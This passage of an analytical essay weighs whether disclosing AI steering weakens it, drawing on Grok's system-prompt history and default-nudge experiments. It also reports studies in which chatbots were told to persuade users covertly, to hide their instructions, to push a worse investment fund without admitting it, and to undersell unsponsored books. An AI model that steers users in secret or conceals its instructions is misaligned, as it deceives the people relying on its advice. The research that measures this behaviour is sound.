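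The published July instructions show the opposite pattern. Anyone could read them on GitHub, but the sentence about media bias was followed by "No need to repeat this to the user." Someone who asked Grok about a news story would not learn from the answer that it had treated the reporters' opinions as biased from the start. xAI could defend allowing well-substantiated unpopular claims, but it would find the presumption about the media harder to justify, since checking whether a source is biased is part of Grok's job.

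### What xAI's published prompts made possible

Publishing the system prompts did let critics test their effect. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's interface for developers. Reporters supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times and compared the answers. One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the mid-May prompt, but gave an answer with the July prompt, The Decoder reported. The newspaper concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok to the right. The test could not have detected anything xAI did outside the prompts, but without the published prompts the reporters would have had only screenshots of old answers.

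The published history also shows that on 12 July, three days after the deletion appears there, xAI added a new line allowing politically incorrect responses as long as they were well substantiated, as Neumann and colleagues document. This is consistent with xAI's finding that the original line had not caused the antisemitic posts. The history does not show how the company decided to restore the permission.

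On 15 July xAI edited the prompts again, after users noticed that Grok 4, its newest model, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what Musk or xAI had said. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead. In a comment in the prompt, which The Decoder (2025) reproduced, xAI said the old behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the model itself. If xAI's account is right, nobody had written an instruction to consult Musk, so users could not have found the bias by reading the prompts, only by watching what Grok did, such as what it searched for.

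xAI also did not publish all its prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website later exposed the prompts for several characters, including a conspiracy theorist instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Someone who chooses to chat with a conspiracy theorist expects conspiracy theories, so the character's label discloses a good deal, but it doesn't disclose that the company wants the character to persuade her.

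### Exposure by others and disclosure by the provider

Users exposed Google's tuning of Gemini through its worst results; Google had not announced it. The same happened with xAI's Grok in February and May. These cases therefore don't show that telling users about steering causes trouble, though a company might draw that conclusion.

Exposure and disclosure give people different information. Someone who first hears about Gemini's tuning from its picture of a Black German soldier in 1943 learns that Google steers the pictures, that the steering has gone badly wrong and that Google hadn't told her. She probably hears this from a critic who has already suggested why Google did it. She would have learned only that Google steers the pictures if she had read on launch day that Gemini varies the people it depicts when a prompt doesn't specify them. If she is angry, she may be objecting to the picture,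 the silence or the policy, so her anger alone doesn't show how she would have reacted to the launch-day notice.

The nearest thing to a comparison is between Google and OpenAI, which had similar aims. OpenAI described its prompt rewriting, including its defects, in October 2023. The rewritten prompts still included requests for "diverse" groups the following spring, weeks after Google had paused its feature. Advance disclosure evidently did not force OpenAI to stop or remove the effect on the pictures. This does not show that disclosure prevented a scandal, because few users read system cards and DALL-E 3 may have made fewer absurd pictures.

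Providers can also face a backlash after disclosing something themselves. xAI had already published its instruction about media bias when people began to complain about Grok's politics, and people also objected to the restriction that Anthropic announced on Claude Fable 5. Neither case is a clean test of disclosure. The complaints about Grok concerned its answers as well as its prompt, and the antisemitic posts followed within days. Anthropic had disclosed the policy but still hid each use of it.

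These cases are also a biased sample. Steering that works well and that nobody minds rarely makes the news, whether or not the company disclosed it, and undiscovered steering never does. A list of famous incidents will therefore make users look angrier about steering than they are, and it can't show how often undisclosed steering stays undiscovered. This matters to a provider deciding whether to disclose, because if it stays silent, users may still find out from someone else, and the example they see may be the worst one.

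## Predicting the effect from experiments on disclosed nudges

The Gemini and Grok incidents can't show how well steering works once people know about it, because nobody ran the same product with and without a notice. Psychologists and economists have tested this with nudges by randomly assigning people to receive the same nudge with or without a notice, then comparing what the two groups choose.

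Many of these experiments test Bovens's conjecture that nudges "work best in the dark", for which he collected no data. His examples included the cafeteria and Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees agree in advance to save more when their pay rises. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) quotes his suggestion that employees may be less willing to join if someone explains the psychology behind it. In 2011, a House of Lords committee thought direct disclosure was ethically better but settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller disclosure might make them less effective.

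### Why knowing might weaken a nudge or strengthen it

The conjecture could be true because of reactance, which may lead a person to reject an option she would otherwise have liked. It could also be true because people deliberately correct for the influence, as with Bovens's car buyers and their radio, even if it doesn't annoy them.

Suppose 20% of people choose an option when nothing is preselected and 50% choose it when it is the default. If everyone who learned of the default corrected for it perfectly, the figure would return to 20%. Reactance could push it below 20%, mainly because of people who dislike being told what to do.

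Disclosure could also have the opposite effect. As in the earlier pension example, it can turn a default's implied recommendation into explicit advice. Being frank about the default may also increase people's trust in whoever set it. If the notice gives a good reason for the default, that reason may persuade them. Even if it gives no reason, people learn from it what someone would like them to do.

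Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, suggest why disclosure might make no difference. A default gives people a starting point, so they think first of reasons to keep it and only later, if at all, of reasons to switch. Telling them about this effect doesn't bring the reasons to switch to mind, just as knowing that a picture is an optical illusion doesn't make the illusion disappear.

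Varying the wording of a notice helps to distinguish these explanations. If reactance matters most, notices that mention influence should weaken a default's effect the most. If people treat defaults as advice, notices that give an attractive purpose should strengthen that effect. If people can't correct for a default, the wording should hardly matter.

### Warning people about the default

Loewenstein and colleagues studied advance directives, forms that tell doctors which treatments a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. They report recruiting 758 Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, who were about 50 on average and received no pay. Each filled in a hypothetical directive covering five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. The researchers had already ticked the boxes on each form, choosing at random whether to refuse the treatments for comfort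 or accept them to prolong life.

Some participants first got a warning that defined defaults as "decisions that go into effect if people don't take actions to do something different" and explained that another group had the opposite boxes ticked. Nobody who read it could reasonably take the default as advice.

Among people who had no warning, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% did when prolonging life was the default, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Among those who had read the warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 9.5 points. The default still worked, but its measured effect was about two-fifths smaller. Loewenstein and colleagues say only that the warning may have weakened it, and some of the drop could be due to chance. Steffel and colleagues cite the study as showing that pointing out a default does not reduce its effect, but these results don't support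 that claim.

Everyone then filled in a second form with no boxes ticked. Among people who had learned about the default only after completing the first form, choices still differed by 11 points depending on which version of that form they had received. Either the default had changed how they thought about the treatments or they wanted to be consistent. On the broader question of whether to live longer or suffer less, more than three-quarters chose comfort whichever option was the default. Participants apparently had firm views on this question, so the default had little effect.

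Steffel and colleagues ran seven experiments with notices that explained how the default was supposed to affect people. In one, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 people on a university campus. Without the explanation, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default, compared with 6% when they had to ask for it. With a sign explaining the default, the figures were 90% and 2%. In another experiment, 363 students chose privacy settings for an imaginary social network. In a third, 429 online workers chose how many extra surveys to complete for two cents each. Disclosure did not measurably reduce the default's effect in either of these two experiments.

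In one experiment, 779 people imagined renting an apartment with optional upgrades, which were either included automatically or added only if the tenant asked for them. Some people saw green upgrades, which a separate group had rated as good for society, and others saw premium ones, which mostly benefited the landlord. Disclosing how the default worked didn't change its effect, measured as the difference in upgrades chosen between the two arrangements. But under both arrangements, people who read the disclosure chose a fifth fewer premium upgrades, an average of 4.88 instead of 6.12. The number of green upgrades hardly changed. For a company, the most important result is the drop in premium upgrades, because the landlord would lose those sales even though the default still worked.

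A follow-up with 817 people tested the landlord's motive and method separately. All of them learned in advance whether he wanted tenants to choose energy-saving upgrades to help the environment or to get a tax break. They chose 8.91 upgrades on average when his motive was environmental and 7.85 when it was the tax break. Explaining how the default worked before they chose, rather than after, made no significant difference to the number of upgrades. It did improve his reputation, with his ethics rated 4.98 out of 7 instead of 4.42.

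Steffel and colleagues reduced the default's effect by having people write down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. All 690 people in the test read the disclosure, and the default's effect was about 4.4 upgrades among those who only read it and 2.4 among those who also wrote notes. In a separate test, making people wait a minute before choosing did not reduce the effect. This supports the idea that people are willing to correct for a default but lack the means to do it. It also means that a company can't assume a notice protects its users from a default that works against them.

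In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used larger sums of real money. They gave 214 students in Rotterdam 10 euros each and asked how much they would give to a climate fund that would buy and retire carbon permits. Most groups saw a button for a default gift of 8 euros. One group also read, "Please consider that the preselected default value might have an influence on your decision." Another group read that the default was "meant to encourage higher contributions", and a third group read both messages.

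Students gave an average of 1.67 euros with no default and 3.24 euros with an undisclosed one. When the default was disclosed, they gave 2.49 euros after reading about its influence, 2.92 after reading about its purpose and 2.85 after reading about both. The differences among the groups with a default were not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 students. From the published averages and spreads, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the influence message runs from an increase of 0.55 euros to a decrease of 2.05. The undisclosed default had added only 1.57 euros, so the experiment can't rule out that this message cancelled the default's effect entirely.

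Große Hokamp and Weimann (2022) ran a laboratory game in which players decided how much to contribute to a shared pot, with a full contribution as the default in the later rounds. Telling players how and why the researchers were using the default did not significantly change overall behaviour either, regardless of when they were told.

### Telling people what the default is for

Notices had much larger effects in experiments by Yavor Paunov and his colleagues. In Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019), *Ethical defaults*, online participants received £0.45 for a supposed five minutes' work and chose how long a study to take part in. For some participants, the researchers preselected "5 to 7 min", which meant working longer than the pay covered. That option was chosen by 22.2% of participants when nothing was preselected and by 49.1% when it was preselected without disclosure.

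The other groups each saw one kind of notice. Among participants told why the researchers had set the default, 85.4% kept the option, as did 83.6% of those told which choice the researchers wanted people to make. Among those told how defaults affect people in general, 60.4% kept it, which was not significantly higher than 49.1%. These percentages cover the 265 of 311 participants who answered every question about the instructions correctly, though the researchers say that including everyone leads to the same conclusions.

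Participants rated the stated purpose as the strongest argument for the default, and those who found the argument stronger were more likely to comply. Ratings of how deceptive the researchers seemed did not differ significantly between groups. These results fit persuasion better than the idea that openness makes people trust whoever set the default.

Volunteering a disclosure may still matter in some settings. *Transparent by choice* also tested a third group, whose notice gave the purpose but said that the law required the disclosure. In the second experiment, 52.5% of that group kept the default, about 8 points more than with no explanation but 19 points fewer than with a voluntary one. A company that discloses only because a regulator requires it to therefore can't be sure that disclosure will lead more people to keep the default.

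Two larger studies tested whether the effect lasts until the next day. Van Rookhuijzen, de Vet and Adriaanse (2023), in *The effect of transparency on the temporal spillover effect of default nudges*, asked people to choose between a 7-minute survey and a 12-minute one for the same pay. One group had nothing preselected, another had the longer survey preselected, and a third had the same default plus a notice about it. The notice said the default "is meant to encourage people to choose the longer version of this questionnaire" and that people are usually unaware of a default's influence. The next day, everyone chose again with no default and no notice.

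In the first study, with 1,270 people, 40.7% chose the longer survey when nothing was preselected, 44.7% with the undisclosed default and 56.9% with the disclosed one. The next day, the figures were 35.4%, 38.4% and 46.5%. In the second study, with 1,258 people, the figures were 36.8%, 49.1% and 55.0% on the first day and 33.5%, 40.5% and 47.8% on the next. An earlier study by the same team found no next-day effect from either version of the default, but an analysis combining all three studies supports the team's conclusion that disclosure does not shorten the effect.

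The undisclosed default had no reliable effect in the first of these studies, so the notice can't simply have preserved an existing effect. Participants presumably took the notice itself as a request. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to comply, and a second mention of what the researchers wanted would increase that pressure.

The table compares the size of the default's effect with and without a notice. For the end-of-life and hot chocolate studies, the effect is the difference between two opposite defaults. For the others, it is the difference from having no default. The survey figures are for the first day.

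| Experiment | What the notice conveyed | Effect without notice | Effect with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues, end-of-life care | Other people have the opposite default | 16.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Steffel and colleagues, hot chocolate | The default and its intended effect | 94 points | 88 points |
| Bruns and colleagues, climate gifts | The default may influence you | €1.57 | €0.82 |
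| Bruns and colleagues, climate gifts | It is meant to raise gifts | €1.57 | €1.25 |
| *Ethical defaults*, study length | How defaults affect people | 26.9 points | 38.2 points |
| *Ethical defaults*, study length | Why the researchers set it | 26.9 points | 63.2 points |
| Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, first study | Its aim and hidden influence | 4.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, second study | Its aim and hidden influence | 12.3 points | 18.2 points |

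The clear gains all come from notices that told people how to help with research. Effects were smaller with the notices in the first four rows, though most of those differences are small or uncertain. A stated purpose seems to help when people like it and complying takes little effort or money. The climate students could also see a worthy purpose, but giving 8 of their 10 euros would have been a much bigger sacrifice than spending a few extra minutes.

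### Who reacts against a disclosed default

The evidence for reactance is weak on average but stronger for some people. In the climate experiment, Bruns and colleagues measured whether students felt angry or thought the default threatened their freedom, and how prone they were to reactance in general. None of the notices significantly increased anger or the sense of threat, and students who were more prone to reactance didn't respond differently. The researchers asked these questions only after the students had chosen.

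In *Nudging*, Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt found that, among 623 people, more kept the default when the researchers disclosed it, but only among those who took longer to decide. In that slower group, people more prone to reactance were more likely to abandon the default. People may need to think about a notice before it can persuade or annoy them, in which case an average across everyone would hide both reactions.

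Reactance may also depend on what the default favours. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reported a study of 343 people in which disclosing a default that went against their preferences increased reactance. That reactance accounted for their greater interest in learning how to record their medical wishes. Most of the other experiments used defaults that few people would strongly object to, and such defaults were unlikely to provoke much reactance.

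### Combining the experiments

In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. They measured each difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges as Hedges' g, which divides the difference by the typical spread of individual participants' results and applies a small correction for sample size. For behaviour, a positive value means disclosure made the nudge more effective.

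Across the 55 results for behaviour, the average effect was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.23. If half of people kept an undisclosed default, an effect of 0.12 would raise that share to about 55%. Bruns and colleagues call this effect medium-sized, but researchers usually call even 0.2 small.

For other outcomes, the meta-analysis found no clear effect. The average effect was 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) for desirable reactions, such as trust in whoever set the nudge, and 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) for undesirable ones, such as feeling that the nudge threatened one's freedom. Five results that were hard to classify averaged 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18). So the better ratings that Steffel's landlord got for explaining himself don't hold in general. A company shouldn't assume that users will either think better of it or resent it for disclosing a nudge.

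The behavioural results varied widely. Bruns and colleagues attribute 83% of the variation to real differences between results rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular notice. They looked for moderators, features of the studies that might explain the differences:

| Behavioural results | Number | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 48 | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
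| Laboratory | 5 | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| Field | 2 | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Nudges that arrange options, mostly defaults | 45 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Nudges that provide information | 9 | −0.06 | −0.19 to 0.06 |
| Environment | 15 | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.07 |
| Health | 8 | 0.05 | −0.18 to 0.28 |
| Helping others | 6 | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 |
| Other subjects | 24 | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.43 |
| Registered in advance | 14 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
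| Not registered in advance | 41 | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

Some of these groups have a clearly positive average and others don't, but no test found a significant difference between groups, so these results don't show that disclosure works online but fails in a laboratory. The "other subjects" row is still informative because it includes several studies whose notices asked people to help researchers. Eleven of its 24 results come from four publications led by Paunov, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Without this group, there is little sign of a benefit.

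Checks for publication bias gave conflicting results. Small studies tended to report larger benefits, which can happen when journals or researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Two methods that use this trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find gave −0.09 (−0.27 to 0.08) and −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.06), so the benefit disappears. A third method, which models how statistical significance affects a result's chance of being published, gave 0.40 (0.16 to 0.63), far above the original average. Bruns and colleagues think the higher estimate reflects a shortage of significant results and the influence of a few very large effects. A fourth check, based on the pattern of significant results, found no sign that false positives were responsible for the behavioural finding, but it suggested some selective reporting of desirable reactions.

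Bruns and colleagues also made a stricter comparison using only studies that included a group with no nudge. They measured disclosed and undisclosed nudges separately against no nudge and found no significant difference between the two effects. This comparison more directly tests whether a nudge keeps its effect when disclosed, but it uses fewer studies. On balance, the positive average is fragile, and a company has more reason to expect a disclosed default to keep its effect than to become more effective.

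An earlier draft of the meta-analysis, *‘Fear of the Light’?* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2023), reached a different conclusion. It reported no difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges, based on 114 results from 19 publications. The average was 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08), or 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.18) after accounting for multiple results from the same study.

The main reason is that the draft pooled choices with feelings and opinions. If a notice made more people keep a default but left their opinions unchanged, combining the two would make the effect on behaviour look smaller. Pooling also mixes measures where a higher score is good, such as how informative people find a notice, with measures where it is bad, such as how threatened they feel. The final version separated these outcomes and added studies published up to July 2024. The two sets of results are closer than they appear, since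 the interval from the draft's fuller analysis includes the later figure of 0.12.

### Whether the conjecture has been falsified

Patrik Michaelsen and Cass Sunstein drew a firmer conclusion in a 2023 book on defaults. In a passage that Bruns and colleagues quote, they report that disclosure does not reduce a default's effect on behaviour, and add, "To that extent, Boven's conjecture has been falsified."

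Michaelsen and Sunstein are right about the strongest version of the conjecture. If defaults worked only on people who didn't know about them, the hot chocolate signs and the survey notices should have removed the effect, and they didn't. The words "to that extent" limit their claim to defaults and behaviour.

But Bovens said that nudges work *best* in the dark, and that an explained nudge "may be less successful". The end-of-life study is consistent with that, since the default may have lost two-fifths of its effect when it was disclosed. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that disclosure has no effect, especially with 40 students in a group. The lowest value consistent with the bias checks, −0.27, would reduce the share of people keeping a default from 50% to about 38%. The average effect is probably less negative than that, but the existing experiments can't rule out a reduction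 that large.

Bovens's own examples also differ from most of the experiments. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 results in the meta-analysis, whereas Bovens was writing about the order of food in a cafeteria and a savings plan that relies on people's dislike of losses. The two field results in the meta-analysis do concern food, and disclosure made almost no difference to them, but two results are weak evidence. The experiments have refuted the claim that disclosure must stop a default from working, but they haven't established that disclosure is harmless for nudges in general.

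### What the experiments leave out

Almost all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, usually with imaginary stakes or small ones, such as an extra five minutes on a survey. A person choosing a pension or a medical treatment has more reason to correct for a default and more time to do so. But she may find the decision so difficult that she keeps the default anyway.

Most of the defaults also had aims that people approve of, such as helping science or the climate. *Transparent by choice* acknowledges that commercial and political defaults are unlikely to have this advantage. The premium upgrades are the best evidence on a self-serving aim. Disclosure reduced purchases of them by a fifth, even though the default worked as well as before. But the upgrades were for an imaginary apartment, so that figure is only a rough guide to what a real company would lose.

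A notice can't affect people who don't read it. In the first experiment in *Transparent by choice*, the voluntary notice was in large type with a brightly coloured frame, and 89% of people who saw it could later identify the default's purpose, compared with 42% for the plainer notice that cited the law. In the second experiment, the notices were equally prominent, and the figures were 84% and 80%. A null result from a notice in small print may therefore show only that people overlooked it. Steffel and colleagues avoided this problem in their apartment studies, where participants must have noticed the disclosure because it changed their opinions of the landlord.

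People often notice a default even without a notice. In the same two experiments, more than four-fifths of participants noticed that the researchers had preselected an option. In the second, half of those who had received no explanation correctly identified the default's purpose from a list of four. These experiments therefore compare a visible nudge with a more fully explained one, and don't show what happens when people discover an influence they could not have seen.

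### When the finding should apply to AI products

The closest match in an AI product is a visible setting. Suppose the doctor app has a ticked box labelled "Add detail to short requests", and a note beside it explains that the company ticked it because most people prefer the fuller pictures. The box is a real default, a bad choice leads to only one disappointing picture, and users can easily share the company's aim. The company should expect about as many people to keep the box ticked as would without the note, and perhaps a few more. It should give the reason first and say that it chose to add the note, provided both are true. If the note mentions only that defaults influence people, the company can't expect the same benefit.

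The finding is a poor guide to steering inside an answer. If the bakery assistant recommends Tallybook because of a sponsor, the owner sees advice that appears impartial, with no ticked box to reveal a preference. The notice would tell her something new and give her a reason to distrust the recommendation. The experiment with premium upgrades suggests that fewer people would buy Tallybook, but it can't be used to estimate how many fewer. If Tallybook were instead a preselected choice on a sign-up page, the default might keep much of its effect even after the company disclosed the sponsorship. That would help the sponsor but not the bakery, and the company would serve the owner better by asking her to compare Tallybook with a rival before she chose.

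These experiments also don't help predict the effect of disclosure on steering that changes an output directly, such as the hospital corridor, because reactance doesn't affect whether the image model follows a rewritten prompt. They don't predict whether varied pictures of doctors would still change viewers' ideas about the profession either, because those viewers aren't choosing among options that a default could influence.

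Most of the experiments measured one choice, and the longest described here lasted two days, whereas someone may use an assistant every day for a year. Over that time, she could learn to ignore a notice, or find the setting and switch it off. The meta-analysis also covers only notices that accompany a nudge, so it provides no direct evidence about policy-level disclosure. A help page that few people open probably won't change a default's effect, because most users won't know any more than they did before.

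## Predicting the effect when people know a chatbot is steered

The nudge experiments mostly tested visible defaults, not slanted chatbot answers. Several research teams have studied slanted answers by deliberately slanting a language model and telling some of its users. Some notices halved the model's influence, while others made no measurable difference. The effect seems to depend partly on what the notice revealed and what people were using the AI for.

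### A writing assistant with a slant

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues, such as the death penalty or votes for felons, with suggestions from an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. A survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved toward that side, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not notice the bias.

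The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in opinions. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this surprised the team because both methods had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers think the suggestions work because users in effect write the biased view themselves. Consistent with this, the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-written arguments did. A reader may find it harder to discount a sentence in her own essay than an argument she knows to be slanted. The explanation seems incomplete, though, because Particle.news reports that attitudes also shifted among people who did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps just reading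 the suggestions affected which reasons came to mind, much as Steffel and colleagues think a default does.

### People who notice a slant on their own

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, chat with a version of GPT-3.5 that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or stayed neutral. They did not tell participants about the slant but checked afterwards who had noticed it. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

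Recognising the bias did not reduce its influence, although people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. This is weak evidence about disclosure, because the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice the bias. A participant might have noticed it because her model's arguments were unusually forceful, which would also have put more pressure on her to agree.

Experts can also follow a slant without mentioning it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking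 points and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They did not know the agent had been steered, so the trial doesn't test disclosure, but it suggests that a notice shown to an expert might never reach the officials who read her recommendation.

### Labels that identify the writer as an AI

A common form of disclosure tells people only that an AI wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether this makes messages less persuasive. Over 1,500 Americans took part, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. They read messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, and others saw no label. The messages moved people's views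 by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved or how accurate people thought the message was.

Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another experiment it describes, disclosure hardly mattered when the AI had tailored messages to the reader's personality.

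An AI may even influence people more when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant chatted with a language model that argued against their opinion, but some thought it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

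Knowing that a text comes from an AI is different from knowing that someone has told the AI to favour one option. The bakery owner already knows she is asking a chatbot, but she doesn't know that its system prompt includes an instruction to favour Tallybook. Learning about that instruction would give her a reason to doubt this particular recommendation.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

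Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot speaking for a campaign. Its system prompt instructed it to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that aim. One group got no notice. A second saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, stating that they were talking to an AI. The third group's card also stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been told not to admit what it was doing.

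Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people saw the instructions. The AI label added little information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Seeing the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence, and people in that group reported mentally arguing against it more.

This experiment comes close to showing users a system prompt in the moment, and it measured perceived legitimacy as well as effect. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative and the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale. They also felt about 5 points out of 100 colder toward the chatbot, but were not significantly angrier. Some of the disapproval may have been a response to the order to conceal, which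 a company could delete. We can't tell from this experiment, because everyone who saw the instructions learned about the aim, the method and the concealment together.

People who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than people who got no notice, so they did not cut the conversation short. But the study required at least two rounds of chat, while a real user could close the window as soon as she saw the card.

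A general warning can also make AI less persuasive. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that language models may present information selectively and that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". Participants then talked with a model that usually argued against their view on a political topic. Warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

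The warning may protect people somewhat more than the measured effect suggests. When people with strong views answer the same question twice, their second answers tend to be a little closer to the middle. The model usually pushed them in that direction too, so some of the movement it appeared to cause would have happened anyway, and no warning could have prevented it.

In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model would take, but this made no significant difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, though both estimates were imprecise. A company that doesn't disclose its steering may therefore still lose some of the effect, because a teacher or a newspaper can give the general warning without seeing the company's prompt. But people in these experiments read the warning just before the conversation, and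 a warning read months earlier might have less effect.

These results seem to conflict with the failed warnings about the writing assistant. One possible reason is that a user in a debate reads someone else's case and can look for flaws in it, whereas a writing assistant contributes to the user's own case. But the teams also used different warnings and models, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

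### Sponsored recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment on steering much like the bakery assistant's. The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive, and made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". When a chatbot described all the books neutrally but listed the sponsored ones first, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

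Another group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, a drop of 5.7 points that was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a rough 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1 point. The warning and labels may have reduced the chatbot's influence a little, but most of it remained.

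The chatbots' methods suggest why. They praised the sponsored books, but the two tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Readers can't tell from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the chatbot has undersold another. Occasionally a chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, once before the researchers explained the experiment and once afterwards. The explanation reduced the share keeping the book by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade. The drop was the same for those who had seen the warning and labels all along, so they apparently learned something new from the full explanation. Most people who kept their book the first time kept it again.

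A final group used a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books without being noticed, and 40.7% chose one. Hidden promotion worked less well than labelled promotion. This doesn't contradict Bovens, because the hidden promotion was also gentler. To avoid detection, the chatbot tailored its pitch less to the reader and described the other books more fully. A company that tells its assistant to hide its promotions may lose more of their effect than one that labels them.

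In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested the effect of disclosing a financial interest. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given contribution, one fund paid more however the index moved. A chatbot promoted one of the two at random, under instructions to be subtle and never admit it (Evidence Investor, *When AI financial advice misleads by design*, 2026). Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund, compared with 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

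In another version, the researchers told investors that the chatbot was their own bank's assistant and that their choice would affect how much someone playing the bank earned. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35% chose the better one, so the disclosure gave no measurable protection. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of disclosure, because the bank's name may have reassured some people while its financial interest worried others.

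The table compares the notices. The measures differ, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | What the notice conveyed | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, writing assistant | The assistant is biased | Attitudes move about 0.5 on a five-point scale | No measured reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy chat | You are talking to an AI | Support rises 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
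| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy chat | The AI's aim and instructions | Support rises 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand, political chat | An AI may have instructions to persuade | Attitudes move 8.4 points | About half as much |
| Salvi and colleagues, book choice | The chatbot promotes these books | 61.2% choose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| Greubel and colleagues, worse fund promoted | The bank profits from your choice | 34% choose the better fund | 35% |

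The notices that clearly worked told people, before a political argument, that the AI might be trying to change their minds. People who want a book or a fund have come for advice instead, and may not know enough to dispute it. The bakery owner is more like them than like someone debating housing policy. If the company adds only a "Sponsored" label, Tallybook will probably keep most of its advantage. A blunter notice, such as "We instruct this assistant to recommend Tallybook and play down its rivals", might reduce that advantage more, but none of these experiments showed shoppers or investors the chatbot's actual instructions.

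### Covert argument over eight weeks

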